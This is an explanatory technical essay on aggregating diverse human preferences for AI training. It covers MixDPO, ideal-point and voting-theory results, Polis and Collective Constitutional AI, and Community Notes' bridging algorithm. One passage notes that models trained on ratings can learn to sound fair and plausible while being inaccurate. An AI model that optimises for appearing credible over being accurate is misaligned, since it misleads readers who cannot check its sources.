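$$P(y \succ y') = \mathbb{E}_{\beta}\big[\sigma(\beta\,\Delta r)\big]$$

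In MixDPO, the gap $\Delta r$ is the same for everyone, so all raters still share one ranking. MixDPO therefore can't represent the Majority population. A beats both B and C 60% of the time in that population, so MixDPO would have to give B and C the same score, but every rater prefers B to C.

Imai and colleagues compared DPO with MixDPO, using either a log-normal or a gamma distribution for sharpness, on two small language models. They used GPT-4-Turbo as a judge to measure how often each trained model's answers beat those of the same model before preference training.

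| Training data and model | DPO | Log-normal | Gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, Pythia-2.8B | 51.1% | 59.6% | 62.3% |
| PRISM, Llama-3.2-1B | 65.0% | 67.6% | 67.9% |
| Community Alignment, Pythia-2.8B | 35.9% | 41.2% | 47.6% |
| Community Alignment, Llama-3.2-1B | 70.7% | 70.8% | 67.5% |
| Anthropic HH, Pythia-2.8B | 69.3% | 71.7% | 58.2% |
| Anthropic HH, Llama-3.2-1B | 71.6% | 73.8% | 54.9% |

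The gamma version produced the paper's headline gain of 11.2 points on PRISM but lost 11 and 17 points on Anthropic's data. The log-normal version never did worse than DPO, though most of its gains were small. In most runs, the learned distribution was wider on PRISM and Community Alignment than on Anthropic's data. Imai and colleagues treat this width as a measure of how diverse a dataset is, but a wide distribution could also mean that some prompts have an obvious better answer and others don't, even if all raters are alike.

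### The mean rater and the median rater

A developer who fits each rater separately but trains one policy for everyone still has to decide how to combine their preferences. With A at 0, B at 1 and C at 1.8, putting 60% of raters at 0 and 40% at 1.3 reproduces the Majority population.

| Response | Average squared distance | Average distance |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.676 | 0.52 |
| B | 0.636 | 0.72 |
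| C | 2.044 | 1.28 |

B has the lowest average squared distance, but A has the lowest average plain distance. The median rater, who has no more than half of the others on either side, is at 0 and also picks A.

The identity that connects PAL to LoRe explains B's win. If $\bar a$ is the mean of all the raters' ideal points,

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \|a_i - x\|^2 = \|\bar a - x\|^2 + \text{the variance of the ideal points}$$

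The variance of the raters' ideal points is the same for every response, so averaging everyone's squared distances gives the ranking of one rater at the mean point. Here that point is 0.52, slightly closer to B than to A. A rater there would rank the responses B > A > C, although no real rater does. A developer who fits an ideal point for each rater and then averages squared distances therefore still ranks responses by a single ideal point.

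The mean of the raters' ideal points minimizes average squared distance, but it can be a point that no rater likes. Suppose half of raters want an answer of 100 words, half want 900, and everyone dislikes an answer more than 200 words from their ideal. Nobody likes an answer of the mean length, 500 words, while a 100-word answer pleases half of raters. Yet the average squared distance is 160,000 for the 500-word answer and 320,000 for the 100-word answer. Average plain distance is 400 words for every length from 100 to 900, so by that measure the compromise is no better or worse than either extreme.

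Squared distance favors compromise because each further step from a rater's ideal counts as worse than the one before. This seems reasonable for medicine doses but less so for political opinions, where someone may find a half-measure nearly as bad as the opposing view. If raters make no mistakes, their comparisons can't show whether to square the distances, because squaring changes nobody's ranking. Noisy choices provide some evidence, because the two kinds of distance predict different choice rates. With a choice sharpness of 1, a rater at 0 would choose B over C 90% of the time if choices depend on squared distance, and 69% if they depend on plain distance. This test works only if the developer knows how sharply the rater chooses and has placed the responses correctly, and it leaves open whether real choices follow any distance.

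### Majority rule on a line and on a plane

In 1948 the economist Duncan Black proved that, for options on a line, the median voter's favorite can't lose a majority vote against any other. For this to hold for raters, each one only needs to have a favorite point and to like responses less the further they are from it on either side. It doesn't matter whether their liking falls with plain or squared distance.

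To prove the result, let $m$ be the median rater's favorite and $y$ any response to its right. At least half of raters have their favorite response at $m$ or further left. They prefer $m$ to $y$, because $m$ is either their favorite or lies between their favorite and $y$. The same argument works for responses to the left. Majority preferences also can't form a cycle, apart from complications with ties. The median depends only on how many raters are on each side, so it doesn't matter how strongly raters near the ends feel. This protects the result from exaggerated answers, but intense opposition from a minority also has no influence.

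In two dimensions, cycles return. The Cyclic population can't fit on a line, because each of the three responses is somebody's last choice and the middle one on a line never is. On a plane, no response has to be in the middle. Put A, B and C at the corners of a triangle with sides of length 1, and place the raters on its sides:

- 40% between A and B, 0.3 from A
- 35% between B and C, 0.3 from B
- 25% between C and A, 0.3 from C

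Each group is 0.3 from its favorite, 0.7 from its second choice and about 0.89 from its last, which reproduces the Cyclic population's rankings. The majority preferences still form a cycle, even though every rater chooses strictly by distance.

Averaging the distances still produces a winner, but only by a small margin. B has the lowest average squared distance (0.425, against 0.435 for A), and A has the lowest average plain distance (0.606, against 0.607 for B). Whichever response the developer picks, most raters prefer some other response.

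Cycles on a plane can involve many more than three responses. In 1976 the political scientist Richard McKelvey showed that if raters choose by distance, every point is available, and no point beats all the others, a chain of majority votes can lead from any point to any other. Whoever sets the order of the votes can then decide the outcome. A learned map usually has many more than two dimensions, so a developer can't rely on Black's theorem just because raters have ideal points. Taking the median on each axis doesn't help either, because the result depends on how the axes are oriented, which is arbitrary in a map learned by a neural network.

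### Averages, the worst-off and products

Other rules give more weight to raters who do badly. Park and colleagues describe a family of rules that runs from the average to the worst-off rater:

$$\text{Agg}_\alpha(r_1,\dots,r_N) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\log\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_i e^{\alpha r_i}\Big)$$

As $\alpha$ approaches 0, this becomes the average reward. As $\alpha$ falls toward minus infinity, only the lowest reward counts, and as it rises toward infinity, only the highest does. In the Majority population with plain distances, the rule picks A at $\alpha = 0$ and switches to B as $\alpha$ falls below about $-1.35$. A developer using the rule has to decide how much inequality matters, because raters' comparisons don't determine $\alpha$.

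MaxMin-RLHF, by Chakraborty and colleagues, is at the egalitarian extreme. It fits a reward model to each group and trains one policy to maximize the expected reward of the worst-off group. If the policy could give only one response in the Majority population, the best choice by this objective would be B. With squared distances and no KL penalty, mixing A and B does better. Giving A 35% of the time and B 65% of the time leaves both groups with an expected utility of −0.65, while always giving B leaves the larger group with −1.

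This calculation doesn't use the sizes of the groups, so the mix would be the same if the group at 1.3 made up 1% of raters instead of 40%. That protects small minorities, but it also gives a tiny group as much influence as everyone else combined. A developer could also change the result by dividing raters into groups differently.

Choosing the response with the highest product of utilities, a method economists associate with John Nash's work on bargaining, is a compromise between maximizing the average utility and maximizing that of the worst-off rater. Doubling one rater's utilities doubles every response's product, so it never changes the winner. But the winner can depend on where each rater's utility is zero. With plain distances, if each rater's least favorite response has zero utility, B wins because A's product is zero. If each rater's utility is instead zero at two units from their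 ideal point, A wins.

| Rule in the Majority population | Winner with squared distance | Winner with plain distance | What it requires of the utilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | B | A | The same unit for all raters |
| Worst-off group, one response | B | B | The same unit and the same zero |
| Product, measured from each rater's least favorite | B | B | A meaningful zero for each rater |
| Median rater | A | A | Nothing, but opinions must lie on a line |

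Rules that protect the worst-off can also reward lying. In an example from Park and colleagues, labelers report probabilities for two answers, and the rule takes the lowest probability anyone gives each answer and rescales the two to add up to 100%. One labeler favors the first answer by 60% to 40%, and all the others favor the second by 80% to 20%. If everyone is honest, the first answer gets 33%. If the lone labeler instead reports about 87% to 13%, the first answer gets the 60% that labeler wants, however many other labelers there are. Park and colleagues show how to remove this incentive by charging each labeler for the harm their report does to others. They suggest taxes or deductions from pay, which companies that collect feedback don't normally use.

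### Why utilities may not be comparable

Coombs titled his 1950 paper "Psychological scaling without a unit of measurement", and the missing unit is still a problem for anyone who adds up raters' utilities. Under the Bradley–Terry model, we can infer only the product of choice sharpness and the utility gap from a rater's choices, so a careful rater with mild preferences and a careless rater with strong ones can give identical answers.

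A shared map doesn't solve this, even though it measures everyone's distance in the same units. Giving $\|x\|^2$ the same weight for everyone only assumes that all raters care equally about each unit, much as Ge and colleagues assumed taste vectors of equal length.

The choice of unit can change which response wins. In the Majority population with plain distances, A wins on average utility. If the 40% at 1.3 answer more consistently, and the fitted model therefore doubles their utilities, the average distance becomes 1.04 for A and 0.84 for B, so B wins. A developer might try to remove such differences by rescaling each rater's utilities from 0 for the worst response to 1 for the best. B also wins under this rescaling, by 0.67 to 0.60, but the result depends on which responses are on the list. For example, replacing C with a response the larger group dislikes less would widen the gap between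 A and B on that group's scale.

Rules that favor the worst-off rater also need a common zero point for all raters' utilities, which is why Shirali and colleagues prefer average utility. But their argument doesn't show that the fitted units are comparable across raters.

### Juries of fitted raters

A developer can avoid comparing utilities by using each fitted rater only to rank responses. Freedman proposes a system that does this each time the model answers. A language model writes several candidate answers, the system draws a jury from the fitted raters, each juror ranks the candidates, and a voting rule picks the one the user sees. Multiplying a juror's weights by any positive number doesn't change the juror's ranking, so larger utilities don't give a juror more influence. The drawback is that the system treats strong and weak preferences the same.

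Using a jury still requires choosing a voting rule. In the Majority population, a jury that matches the population picks A under plurality, instant runoff and Copeland's rule, but B under the Borda count. Freedman mainly uses instant runoff because it is independent of clones.

Freedman tested the idea on simulated people from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries. Each had weights on six moral concerns, such as care, loyalty and purity, which Freedman set by hand to reflect rough expectations about each period. The system fitted each person's weights from their comparisons, and the resulting jurors ordered 86% to 91% of pairs of new answers correctly. Juries of 30 then voted on answers about gender equality, marriage and witchcraft under four voting rules. The rules agreed on the most frequent winner in seven of nine cases when all the jurors came from one century, but on only one of three questions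 when the jurors came equally from all three. In these mixed juries, plurality and instant runoff selected the 16th-century juries' favorite answer on gender equality, while Borda and Copeland selected the 20th-century juries' favorite.

These results come from three questions and invented voters, so they are weak evidence of how often the choice of rule would matter in practice, but they fit the theory. Voting rules tend to give the same result when voters agree, so the choice of rule matters most for the diverse populations that juries are supposed to serve.

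Drawing a jury at random also makes the answers vary. On the marriage question, the most frequent instant-runoff winner for mixed juries won only 41% of 200 draws. In the Majority population, a jury of 30 contains more raters from the 40% group than from the 60% group about one time in ten. Two users who ask the same question could therefore get different answers because their juries differ. Larger juries make this rarer, and using every fitted rater prevents it, but both take more computation for each answer.

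Fitted jurors also depend on the shared scores. Freedman suggests keeping those scores fixed and recruiting new raters as opinions change, since fitting a few weights takes much less compute than retraining. This works as long as people only change how much they care about concerns the scores already represent. If a new concern appears that none of the scores capture, adding jurors won't help, because their votes can't reflect it.

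## Mapping opinions from agree and disagree votes

Besides asking raters to judge a model's responses, a developer can let people write short statements, for example about how a chatbot should behave, and vote on each other's. The best-known tool for this is Polis, an open-source website first developed in 2012, which Taiwan has used to work out rules for companies such as Uber. Each rater sees one statement at a time and can agree, disagree or pass, but not reply. Polis uses the votes to draw an opinion map, sorts the raters into groups on that map and finds the statements that every group tends to support.

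### From a table of votes to a map

To make the map, Polis (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, 2021) puts the votes into a table with a row for each rater and a column for each statement. An agree vote counts as $+1$, a disagree vote as $-1$ and a pass as 0. Most raters see only some statements, so the table has gaps. Polis fills each gap with the average vote on that statement and drops raters who voted on fewer than seven statements.

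Filling each gap with the statement's average vote assumes that people who didn't see a statement would have voted, on average, like those who did. It also makes people who cast few votes look moderate, because the next step subtracts each statement's average from its column. This turns every filled gap into zero and pulls raters with many gaps toward the centre of the map. Polis corrects for this by multiplying each rater's position by $\sqrt{C/C_p}$, where $C$ is the number of statements and $C_p$ is the number the rater voted on. With 98 statements, someone who cast seven votes ends up 3.7 times further from the centre, so those seven votes have a large effect on their position. Small and colleagues call their handling of gaps "somewhat ad hoc".

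Polis then applies principal component analysis, which finds the pattern of votes that raters differ on most, and then the pattern that captures most of the remaining differences. Together they approximate rater $i$'s vote on statement $j$ as

$$v_{ij} \approx m_j + a_{i1}\,b_{j1} + a_{i2}\,b_{j2}$$

Here $m_j$ is the statement's average vote, $a_{i1}$ and $a_{i2}$ are the rater's coordinates on the map, and $b_{j1}$ and $b_{j2}$ measure how strongly the statement divides people along each axis.

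In Taiwan's 2015 conversation about Uber, 1,238 raters and 98 statements remained after moderation and the seven-vote rule. The first axis separated supporters of Uber from opponents and captured 22% of the variation in votes. The second was mostly about regulation and captured 6.2%. A map with these two axes leaves out more than 70% of the variation.

The formula is a weighted sum, so predicted agreement with a statement rises steadily in one direction across the map. People with ideal points don't vote like that. Suppose three equal groups want answers of about 100, 300 and 900 words, and each group agrees only with the statement that proposes its own length. Any two groups disagree about two of the three statements, so the groups are all equally far apart. Principal component analysis places them at the corners of a triangle and finds two equally important axes, although answer length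 alone accounts for every vote.

Something similar may have happened in the Uber conversation, where Small and colleagues noticed that the raters most opposed to regulation tended to have the strongest views for or against Uber. Principal component analysis often produces an arch like this when opinions vary along one line, so the second axis may be partly a distortion of the first. People with strong views about Uber may also really have disliked regulation more.

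Principal component analysis will produce a map from any table of numbers. Here, the map describes which votes tend to go together across the population, but it doesn't model how anyone chooses. *PCA*, a short explanation by the Computational Democracy Project, the nonprofit that maintains Polis, claims only that raters who tend to agree appear closer together. It doesn't claim that people agree with whatever statement is nearest to them, which an ideal-point model would assume.

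### Dividing the map into groups

Polis forms opinion groups with k-means clustering. The algorithm places $K$ centres on the map, assigns each rater to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its raters, and repeats until the groups stop changing. Polis tries every $K$ from 2 to 5 and keeps the one with the best silhouette score, which is high when raters are much closer to their own group than to the nearest other group. A new value of $K$ must score best four times in a row before Polis adopts it, which keeps the display from flickering as votes arrive.

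K-means works best when groups are compact, round and similar in size. A group whose distinctive views don't show up on the first two axes will be mixed in with the others. Because $K$ is never 1, Polis always finds at least two groups, even if opinions form one continuous cloud. A developer therefore can't conclude that people are divided just because the map shows two groups.

### Group-informed consensus

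The groups matter because Polis uses them to decide which statements count as common ground. For each group $g$ and statement $c$, it estimates the chance that a member agrees as

$$P(g,c) = \frac{1 + N_{\text{agree}}(g,c)}{2 + N(g,c)}$$

where $N(g,c)$ is the number of votes the group has cast on the statement. The added 1 and 2 smooth the estimate. A group with no votes gets 50%, and a group with three agree votes out of three gets 80% instead of 100%. The score of a statement is the product of these rates over all the groups:

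$$\text{consensus}(c) = \prod_{g} P(g,c)$$

A product is high only if every factor is fairly high, so a large group's approval can't make up for a small group's rejection. Small and colleagues present this as protection against the tyranny of the majority. The product resembles the Nash product from the previous section, but it multiplies groups' agreement rates instead of raters' utilities.

Suppose one group contains 80% of raters and another contains 20%. The groups disagree on statement 1 but not on statement 2. The table leaves out the smoothing.

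| | Statement 1 | Statement 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement in the 80% group | 90% | 65% |
| Agreement in the 20% group | 30% | 65% |
| Overall approval | 78% | 65% |
| Product over the two groups | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| Product with the large group split in two | 0.243 | 0.275 |
| Product with the large group split in three | 0.219 | 0.179 |

Statement 1 has the higher overall approval, and statement 2 has the higher product. But if k-means splits the large group into three parts with the same opinions about these two statements, statement 1 has the higher product, even though nobody has changed a vote. K-means could make this split if the three parts differ on other statements. The winner can therefore depend on $K$, which Polis chooses by how neatly the groups separate on the map.

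Other formulas avoid this. Scoring each statement by its lowest agreement rate picks statement 2 no matter how many identical parts the large group is split into. Raising each group's rate to the power of its share of raters before multiplying also makes splitting harmless, but statement 1 then scores 0.72 and statement 2 scores 0.65, so the small group loses most of its protection. A developer who wants to protect minorities still has to decide which groups deserve equal weight, which a clustering algorithm can't determine.

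### Collective Constitutional AI

Huang and colleagues ran their public vote on rules for an AI model as a Polis conversation. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, a project by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, they used the results to train a language model. A survey company recruited the participants, who roughly matched the US adult population in age, gender, income and region.

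The researchers first removed statements that were hateful, nonsensical, irrelevant or duplicates. Polis found two opinion groups, which agreed on most of the remaining statements. The researchers then selected statements with high group-informed consensus, merged those that expressed similar ideas and rewrote them as instructions for comparing two responses. A statement that the AI should be X became an instruction to choose the response that is more X. The resulting constitution had 75 principles, and about half of its ideas also appeared in the one Anthropic's staff had written.

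Next, they used Constitutional AI to train one model on each constitution, with a reward model fitted to an AI model's comparisons. The model trained on the public constitution showed less bias than the other in all nine categories of a benchmark of social stereotypes. The two models did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and people found them equally helpful and harmless. The models also expressed similar political opinions. On contentious questions, the model trained on the public constitution was more likely to reframe the topic positively, while the other tended to refuse.

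These differences are modest, and the experiment can't show that public voting caused them, because it compared one public constitution with one company constitution, and the two also differed in wording and number of principles. There were also few votes per statement, about 34 if spread evenly, or 17 from each of two equal groups. An agreement rate estimated from 17 votes is often wrong by ten percentage points or more. The statements that passed moderation probably received more than 34 votes each.

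Merging duplicates also affects the result. Constitutional AI normally draws one principle at random for each comparison, so a principle that appeared in two versions would influence twice as many comparisons. The researchers' editing therefore helped decide how much each idea counted, and participants didn't vote on the editing.

### Criticisms of Polis

Huang and colleagues recruited a matched sample, but most Polis conversations are open to anyone who hears about them. For the Uber conversation, organizers invited taxi and Uber drivers and bought Facebook advertisements aimed at a range of places and both genders, until they had at least as many people as an ordinary opinion poll. A large sample doesn't correct for who chose to join. Even high turnout can leave out most residents. *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis* (Small, Vendrov and colleagues, 2023)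 reports that 2,000 of the 65,000 residents of Bowling Green, Kentucky, or about 3%, took part in a 2018 conversation, which is about ten times the usual rate or more for a deliberative exercise.

Polis also influences which statements people vote on. It draws the next statement at random, with a probability proportional to

$$\Big[P_{\text{agree}}\,(1 - P_{\text{pass}})\,(1 + E)\,\big(1 + 2^{\,3 - N/5}\big)\Big]^2$$

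where $N$ is the number of votes so far and $E$ is how far the statement would move a rater from the centre of the map. Because of the square, a statement with 80% agreement appears four times as often as one with 40% agreement, if they are otherwise alike. The last factor helps new statements, falling from 9 with no votes to 1.5 after 20. The method directs people's limited time to statements that are popular or informative, but it also means that votes aren't missing at random, which undermines the averages Polis uses to fill gaps. Small and colleagues acknowledge this. They add that early statements collect more votes than late ones, and they plan to notify people when new statements arrive.

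Raters can also see the map and the leading statements while they are still voting, unless organizers turn the display off. Polis's makers hoped that seeing common ground would help people move past a deadlock, but it could also persuade some to vote with their group. The Computational Democracy Project's *Criticisms of the Methodology* says observers have reasonably asked whether Polis is meant to survey opinion or to develop consensus, and leaves the question to future discussion. As of 2021, nobody had measured how much the display changes votes. Until someone does, results from conversations where the map was visible are weak evidence of what people thought beforehand.

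A more basic objection is that overlapping votes aren't consensus. For *Computing consensus*, Connor (2026) interviewed by email the leader of a Dutch civic association that had tried Polis once and given it up. He found no substantive connection between the statements Polis listed as consensus, and he thought people could reach consensus only by talking in person. Connor, a linguistic anthropologist, argues that Polis produces "illusions of consensus" by treating agreement as a pattern to compute. The Computational Democracy Project did not respond to her requests for comment. She describes consensus statements as those with the most agree votes in each opinion group, but under the published formula they are statements that all the groups tend to accept.

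In the Uber conversation, supporters and opponents agreed that regulation should be fair but not on whether Uber was already regulated enough, so part of the consensus came from vague wording. But they also agreed that Uber drivers should have liability insurance, which is specific enough to write into law. Polis's makers see the lack of replies as an advantage because nobody can drag the conversation off topic. In Taiwan, face-to-face meetings followed the online vote, and Polis seems better suited to finding topics for such meetings than to replacing them.

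Polis maps opinions from votes alone, whereas some other opinion maps start from text embeddings. It therefore works in any language, but it can't detect when two statements make the same point. Small, Vendrov and colleagues propose using language models to sort statements into topics and summarize results, with people checking the output. In Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, a language model writes the statements that a group votes on.

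### How Community Notes works

X's fact-checking program, Community Notes, uses a related map to decide what to publish. Users write short notes that correct misleading posts, and other users rate them as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X shows a note under a post only if people who usually disagree with each other tend to find it helpful. This is an example of bridging-based ranking, a family of methods that promote content that people on both sides of a divide support. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) describes a project with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders that applied the same model to agree votes on statements.

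The model predicts rater $u$'s rating of note $n$ as

$$\hat r_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

Ratings run from 0 (not helpful) to 1 (helpful). The overall mean is $\mu$, and the rater term $i_u$ is higher for people who rate generously. The factors $f_u$ and $f_n$ place raters and notes on a line. Their product raises the predicted rating when they have the same sign and lowers it when their signs differ. X judges a note by its note term $i_n$, the part of the ratings that the other terms don't explain. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026), which reruns the core of the published code, classifies a note as helpful if $i_n$ is at least 0.40 and as not helpful if it is −0.08 or lower. Notes between these limits need more ratings.

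Training minimizes the squared prediction errors plus a penalty on large parameters. As *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) explains, the penalty is five times heavier on the rater and note terms (0.15) than on the factors (0.03), so training attributes ratings to viewpoint as far as possible. Suppose five people with a factor of 1 all rate a note helpful, but the mean and their rater terms predict only 0.4. The penalty is lowest if 0.5 of the remaining 0.6 goes to the note factor and only 0.1 to the note term, so the note stays unpublished. If some of the five have a factor of −1 instead, the note factor can't raise the prediction for one side without lowering it for the other. When raters are evenly balanced between the sides, nearly all of the 0.6 goes to the note term, and the note is published.

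The note term is the model's prediction for a rater at zero, after removing the mean and the rater term, so it depends on where zero is. The ratings don't determine where zero is, because adding a constant $c$ to every rater's factor and subtracting $c f_n$ from every note term leaves all the predictions unchanged. In the example with statements 1 and 2, suppose the large and small groups are two units apart. If zero is halfway between them, a rater there would approve of statement 1 60% of the time and statement 2 65% of the time, so statement 2 scores higher. If zero is at the average rater, statement 1 gets 78%, its overall approval, and the small group is no longer protected.

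Only the penalties determine where the zero point falls. The penalty on rater factors pulls it toward the average rater. The heavier penalty on note terms pulls it toward the position where predicted approval varies least between notes. That position is usually somewhere between camps that like different notes. Splitting the large group into parts at the same position changes nothing, because the model has no list of groups.

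### When people disagree about more than one thing

The published code has grown since the program began. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, list additional models for newer regions, particular topics and separate groups of raters. They also describe filters for unreliable raters, minimum numbers of helpful ratings and a rule that the size of a note's factor must be below 0.5. But every model still places people on a single line. According to its documentation, X uses one dimension to avoid overfitting and expects to add more as the data grow.

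Andreou and Sirivianos tested whether one axis is enough by predicting unseen ratings. On a scale from 0 to 1, the typical error was 0.377 with no axes, 0.309 with one, 0.290 with two and 0.289 with three. The first axis seems to run from political left to right. Notes about COVID and Ukraine are furthest from the centre on the second axis, which they interpret as trust in institutions. To check that this axis didn't just reflect the notes' topics, they learned raters' positions without any notes on COVID or Ukraine, then predicted ratings of those notes. The second axis reduced the error by 0.064 for COVID and 0.070 for Ukraine, more than the first axis did.

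That is good evidence of a second dimension but weaker evidence of what it measures. Nobody asked these raters whether they trust institutions. Andreou and Sirivianos could not rule out that the second axis partly reflects raters' leniency or a curved version of the first axis, which would be the same kind of distortion as the triangle above. Differences between regions may also contribute.

A single political axis can miss other disagreements. Suppose half the raters in each political camp trust health agencies and find a note about vaccines helpful, while the other half distrust the agencies and don't find it helpful. Because left and right both rate the note helpful 50% of the time, a model with only a political axis treats it as mediocre and uncontroversial, even though it is divisive and half the raters strongly support it.

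Notes like this seldom appear on X. Among notes that barely divided left from right and had at least 100 ratings, X published 71.5% of those nearest the centre of the second axis and 11.7% of those furthest from it. Adding a second factor wouldn't change this unless X also changed the rule. In the vaccine example, the note term still reflects 50% support, and Andreou and Sirivianos found that real notes of this kind had low note terms in both versions. A new rule that required agreement across both divides would be stricter than the present one, and a rule that accepted agreement across either would be more permissive.

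Even on a single axis, if one side believes a false claim, its supporters can keep the correction from appearing by rating it unhelpful. *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2026) analysed 1.9 million notes and compared the factor with separate measures of ideology in 13 countries. It found that the factor broadly matched left and right, and that the system left too much polarizing content without notes around recent elections. In simulations, *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found that the algorithm suppresses a substantial share of helpful notes, and that small coordinated groups can influence which notes appear.

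### AI-written notes and ratings as a training signal

The algorithm uses only ratings, so it can score a note whether a person or a machine wrote it. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposed letting language models write notes while only people rate them. The ratings would also be used to train the models, a method the paper calls reinforcement learning from community feedback. A model trained this way learns to write notes that people on different sides find helpful, whereas ordinary RLHF rewards responses with a high average win rate.

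In a field test, *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), 13.07% of a language model's notes reached helpful status, compared with 18.02% of notes by people. But only 1.12% of the model's notes were rated not helpful, compared with 4.13% of notes by people. The test probably understates the model's success rate, because its notes went up later and collected fewer ratings, and the algorithm holds back notes with few ratings. The model had a higher success rate than 84.7% of human writers, which suggests that a minority of people write most of the notes that succeed.

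X now uses AI writers at scale. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) reports that they supported an 86.0% increase in the number of helpful notes shown widely on the platform. Most of the successful AI notes were on posts where no person had proposed a note, so they mainly extend coverage. Community feedback guides the training of one of these writers, but the comparison with other AI writers doesn't isolate the effect of that feedback, because it doesn't control for cost or for how many posts each writer could choose from.

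*How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) describes another system on X, in which people and a language model work on the same note. An experienced note writer flags a post, the model drafts a note, and people rate it and suggest changes. The model can then revise the note, especially if people rate the current version not helpful.

Training on ratings also rewards the model for sounding fair, even when it is inaccurate. Raters usually can't check every source, so both camps may support a calm, plausible note even if it is wrong. The KL penalty limits this problem in RLHF.

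### Opinion maps compared with reward models

Reward models and opinion maps differ in what they ask people, what they assume and how much power they give a minority.

| | Pooled reward model | Polis | Community Notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people judge | Which of two responses is better | Whether they accept a statement | How helpful a note is |
| Main assumption | One score explains everyone's choices | Raters form two to five groups on a flat map | Disagreement lies along one line |
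| Influence of a larger group | Grows with its share of the comparisons | The same as any other group's | Limited, depending on where zero lies |
| Who can block an outcome | No minority, unless its votes change the average | Any group in which almost nobody agrees | A camp that rates the note unhelpful |

In the example with statements 1 and 2, at least 55% of the large group agree with both, and their votes don't show which one they prefer.

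The result also depends on how much raters must like a response before they agree with it. Suppose each rater in the Majority population agrees with their two favourite responses. Everyone then agrees with B, while 60% agree with A and 40% with C. B wins on overall approval and on group-informed consensus, as it does under a reward model. If raters agree only with their favourite, A leads by 60% to 40%, and every response has a consensus score of zero before smoothing because in at least one group nobody agrees with it.

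In the Cyclic population, every response is some group's last choice. If raters again agree with their top two, overall approval is 65% for A, 75% for B and 60% for C, but the consensus score is zero for all three because each response has a group that rejects it. With 100 raters and smoothing, B gets the highest score, 0.035, but only because the group that rejects B is the smallest, and smoothing raises the smallest group's agreement rate the most.

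A bridging rule can reasonably publish nothing when no option has support across groups, and X leaves most proposed notes unpublished. A chatbot has to give some response to every prompt, even if it is a refusal, so blocking the alternatives means choosing the developer's default. Collective Constitutional AI avoids part of this problem by having people vote on principles, since a constitution can omit a principle that divides them. The model must still respond when the principles conflict, and the reward model then determines its answer.

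## Testing whether preferences fit the assumed model

Every method described so far returns a result whether or not its assumption about preferences is true. A reward model assigns scores even if raters disagree about everything, and PAL fits an ideal point for each rater even if nobody chooses outputs by their distance from such a point. To test an assumption, a developer has to look for evidence that could contradict it, and what to look for depends on how it might be wrong.

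### How preferences can depart from distance

Raters can depart from a distance model in at least four ways, and some of these also rule out a single score.

| Departure | Example | Does it fit a distance model? | Does it fit a single score? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone wants more of a quality | All raters prefer the more accurate of two answers | Yes, with an extra dimension | Yes |
| Some features are vetoes | Some raters reject any answer that contains swearing | Yes, with an extra dimension | Only if all raters share the veto |
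| The alternatives matter | A rater prefers 200 words to 600, but picks 600 once a 1,500-word answer is also on offer | No | No |
| One rater is inconsistent | A rater prefers A to B and C to A for honesty, but B to C for helpfulness | No | No |

Political scientists have long dealt with the first departure, since most voters prefer a competent candidate wherever that candidate stands. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Multidimensional Spatial Models of Elections* describes the usual remedy, which adds a quality score $v_y$ to the distance:

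$$v_y - \|a - x_y\|^2$$

If everyone agrees on the quality scores, an ordinary distance model with one more dimension gives the same rankings. In that dimension, every rater is at zero and each response $y$ is at $\sqrt{V - v_y}$, where $v_y$ is its quality score and $V$ is the highest score. This adds $V - v_y$ to the squared distance between the response and each rater, so a lower quality score moves a response further from everyone.

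People who rate AI outputs probably value some of the same qualities. In *LFQA-HP-1M*, Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026) collected 1.3 million human judgments comparing pairs of long answers and used a sample of about 5,000 to find which qualities predict people's choices. Coherence and completeness were the strongest positive predictors. These results are averages over many people, so they don't show that every rater wants more of both.

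An extra dimension can also represent a veto. The new coordinate could be 1 for answers that contain swearing and 0 for the rest. A rater at 0.5 on this axis is equally far from both kinds of answer and doesn't care about swearing, while a rater at −50 penalizes it by 101 units of squared distance, enough to outweigh ordinary differences in length or tone. Each further veto that only some raters have may need another dimension.

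Extra dimensions can't help with the last two departures, because every map gives a rater at a fixed point one consistent ranking. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) shows how easily a rater could cycle by switching criteria. Among responses rated separately for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness, it finds sets of three that form a cycle if the criterion changes from one comparison to the next. The paper constructs these cycles from the ratings, so they don't show how often real raters switch criteria. The noisy versions of both models do allow for occasional random mistakes.

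### Predicting each rater's hidden choices

The most direct test is to hide some of each rater's comparisons, fit the model to the rest and predict the hidden ones. The table shows how many choices a developer could predict in the two invented populations if the three pairs are equally common.

| Method of prediction | Majority population | Cyclic population |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry scores fitted to pooled comparisons | 66.7% | 50% |
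| The best single ranking | 73.3% | 60% |
| Each rater's own ranking | 100% | 100% |

In the Cyclic population, the fitted scores predict individual choices no better than a coin toss.

Real raters make mistakes, so even a perfect model wouldn't predict 100% of their choices. Asking them some questions twice helps estimate the highest accuracy a model could reach. Suppose they repeat their first answer 82% of the time. If all comparisons are equally noisy, they give their usual answer 90% of the time, since $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82$, and no model can predict more than 90% of their choices. A model that predicts 88% is then close to perfect, while one that predicts 70% fails to capture part of the raters' preferences.

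### Stochastic transitivity

A second test needs only win rates. Suppose one set of scores explains everyone's choices, and raters choose the better response more reliably when the gap is wider. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, the gap between A and C is at least as wide as either of the other two. So A should beat C at least as often as A beats B or B beats C:

$$P(A \succ C) \ge \max\big(P(A \succ B),\, P(B \succ C)\big)$$

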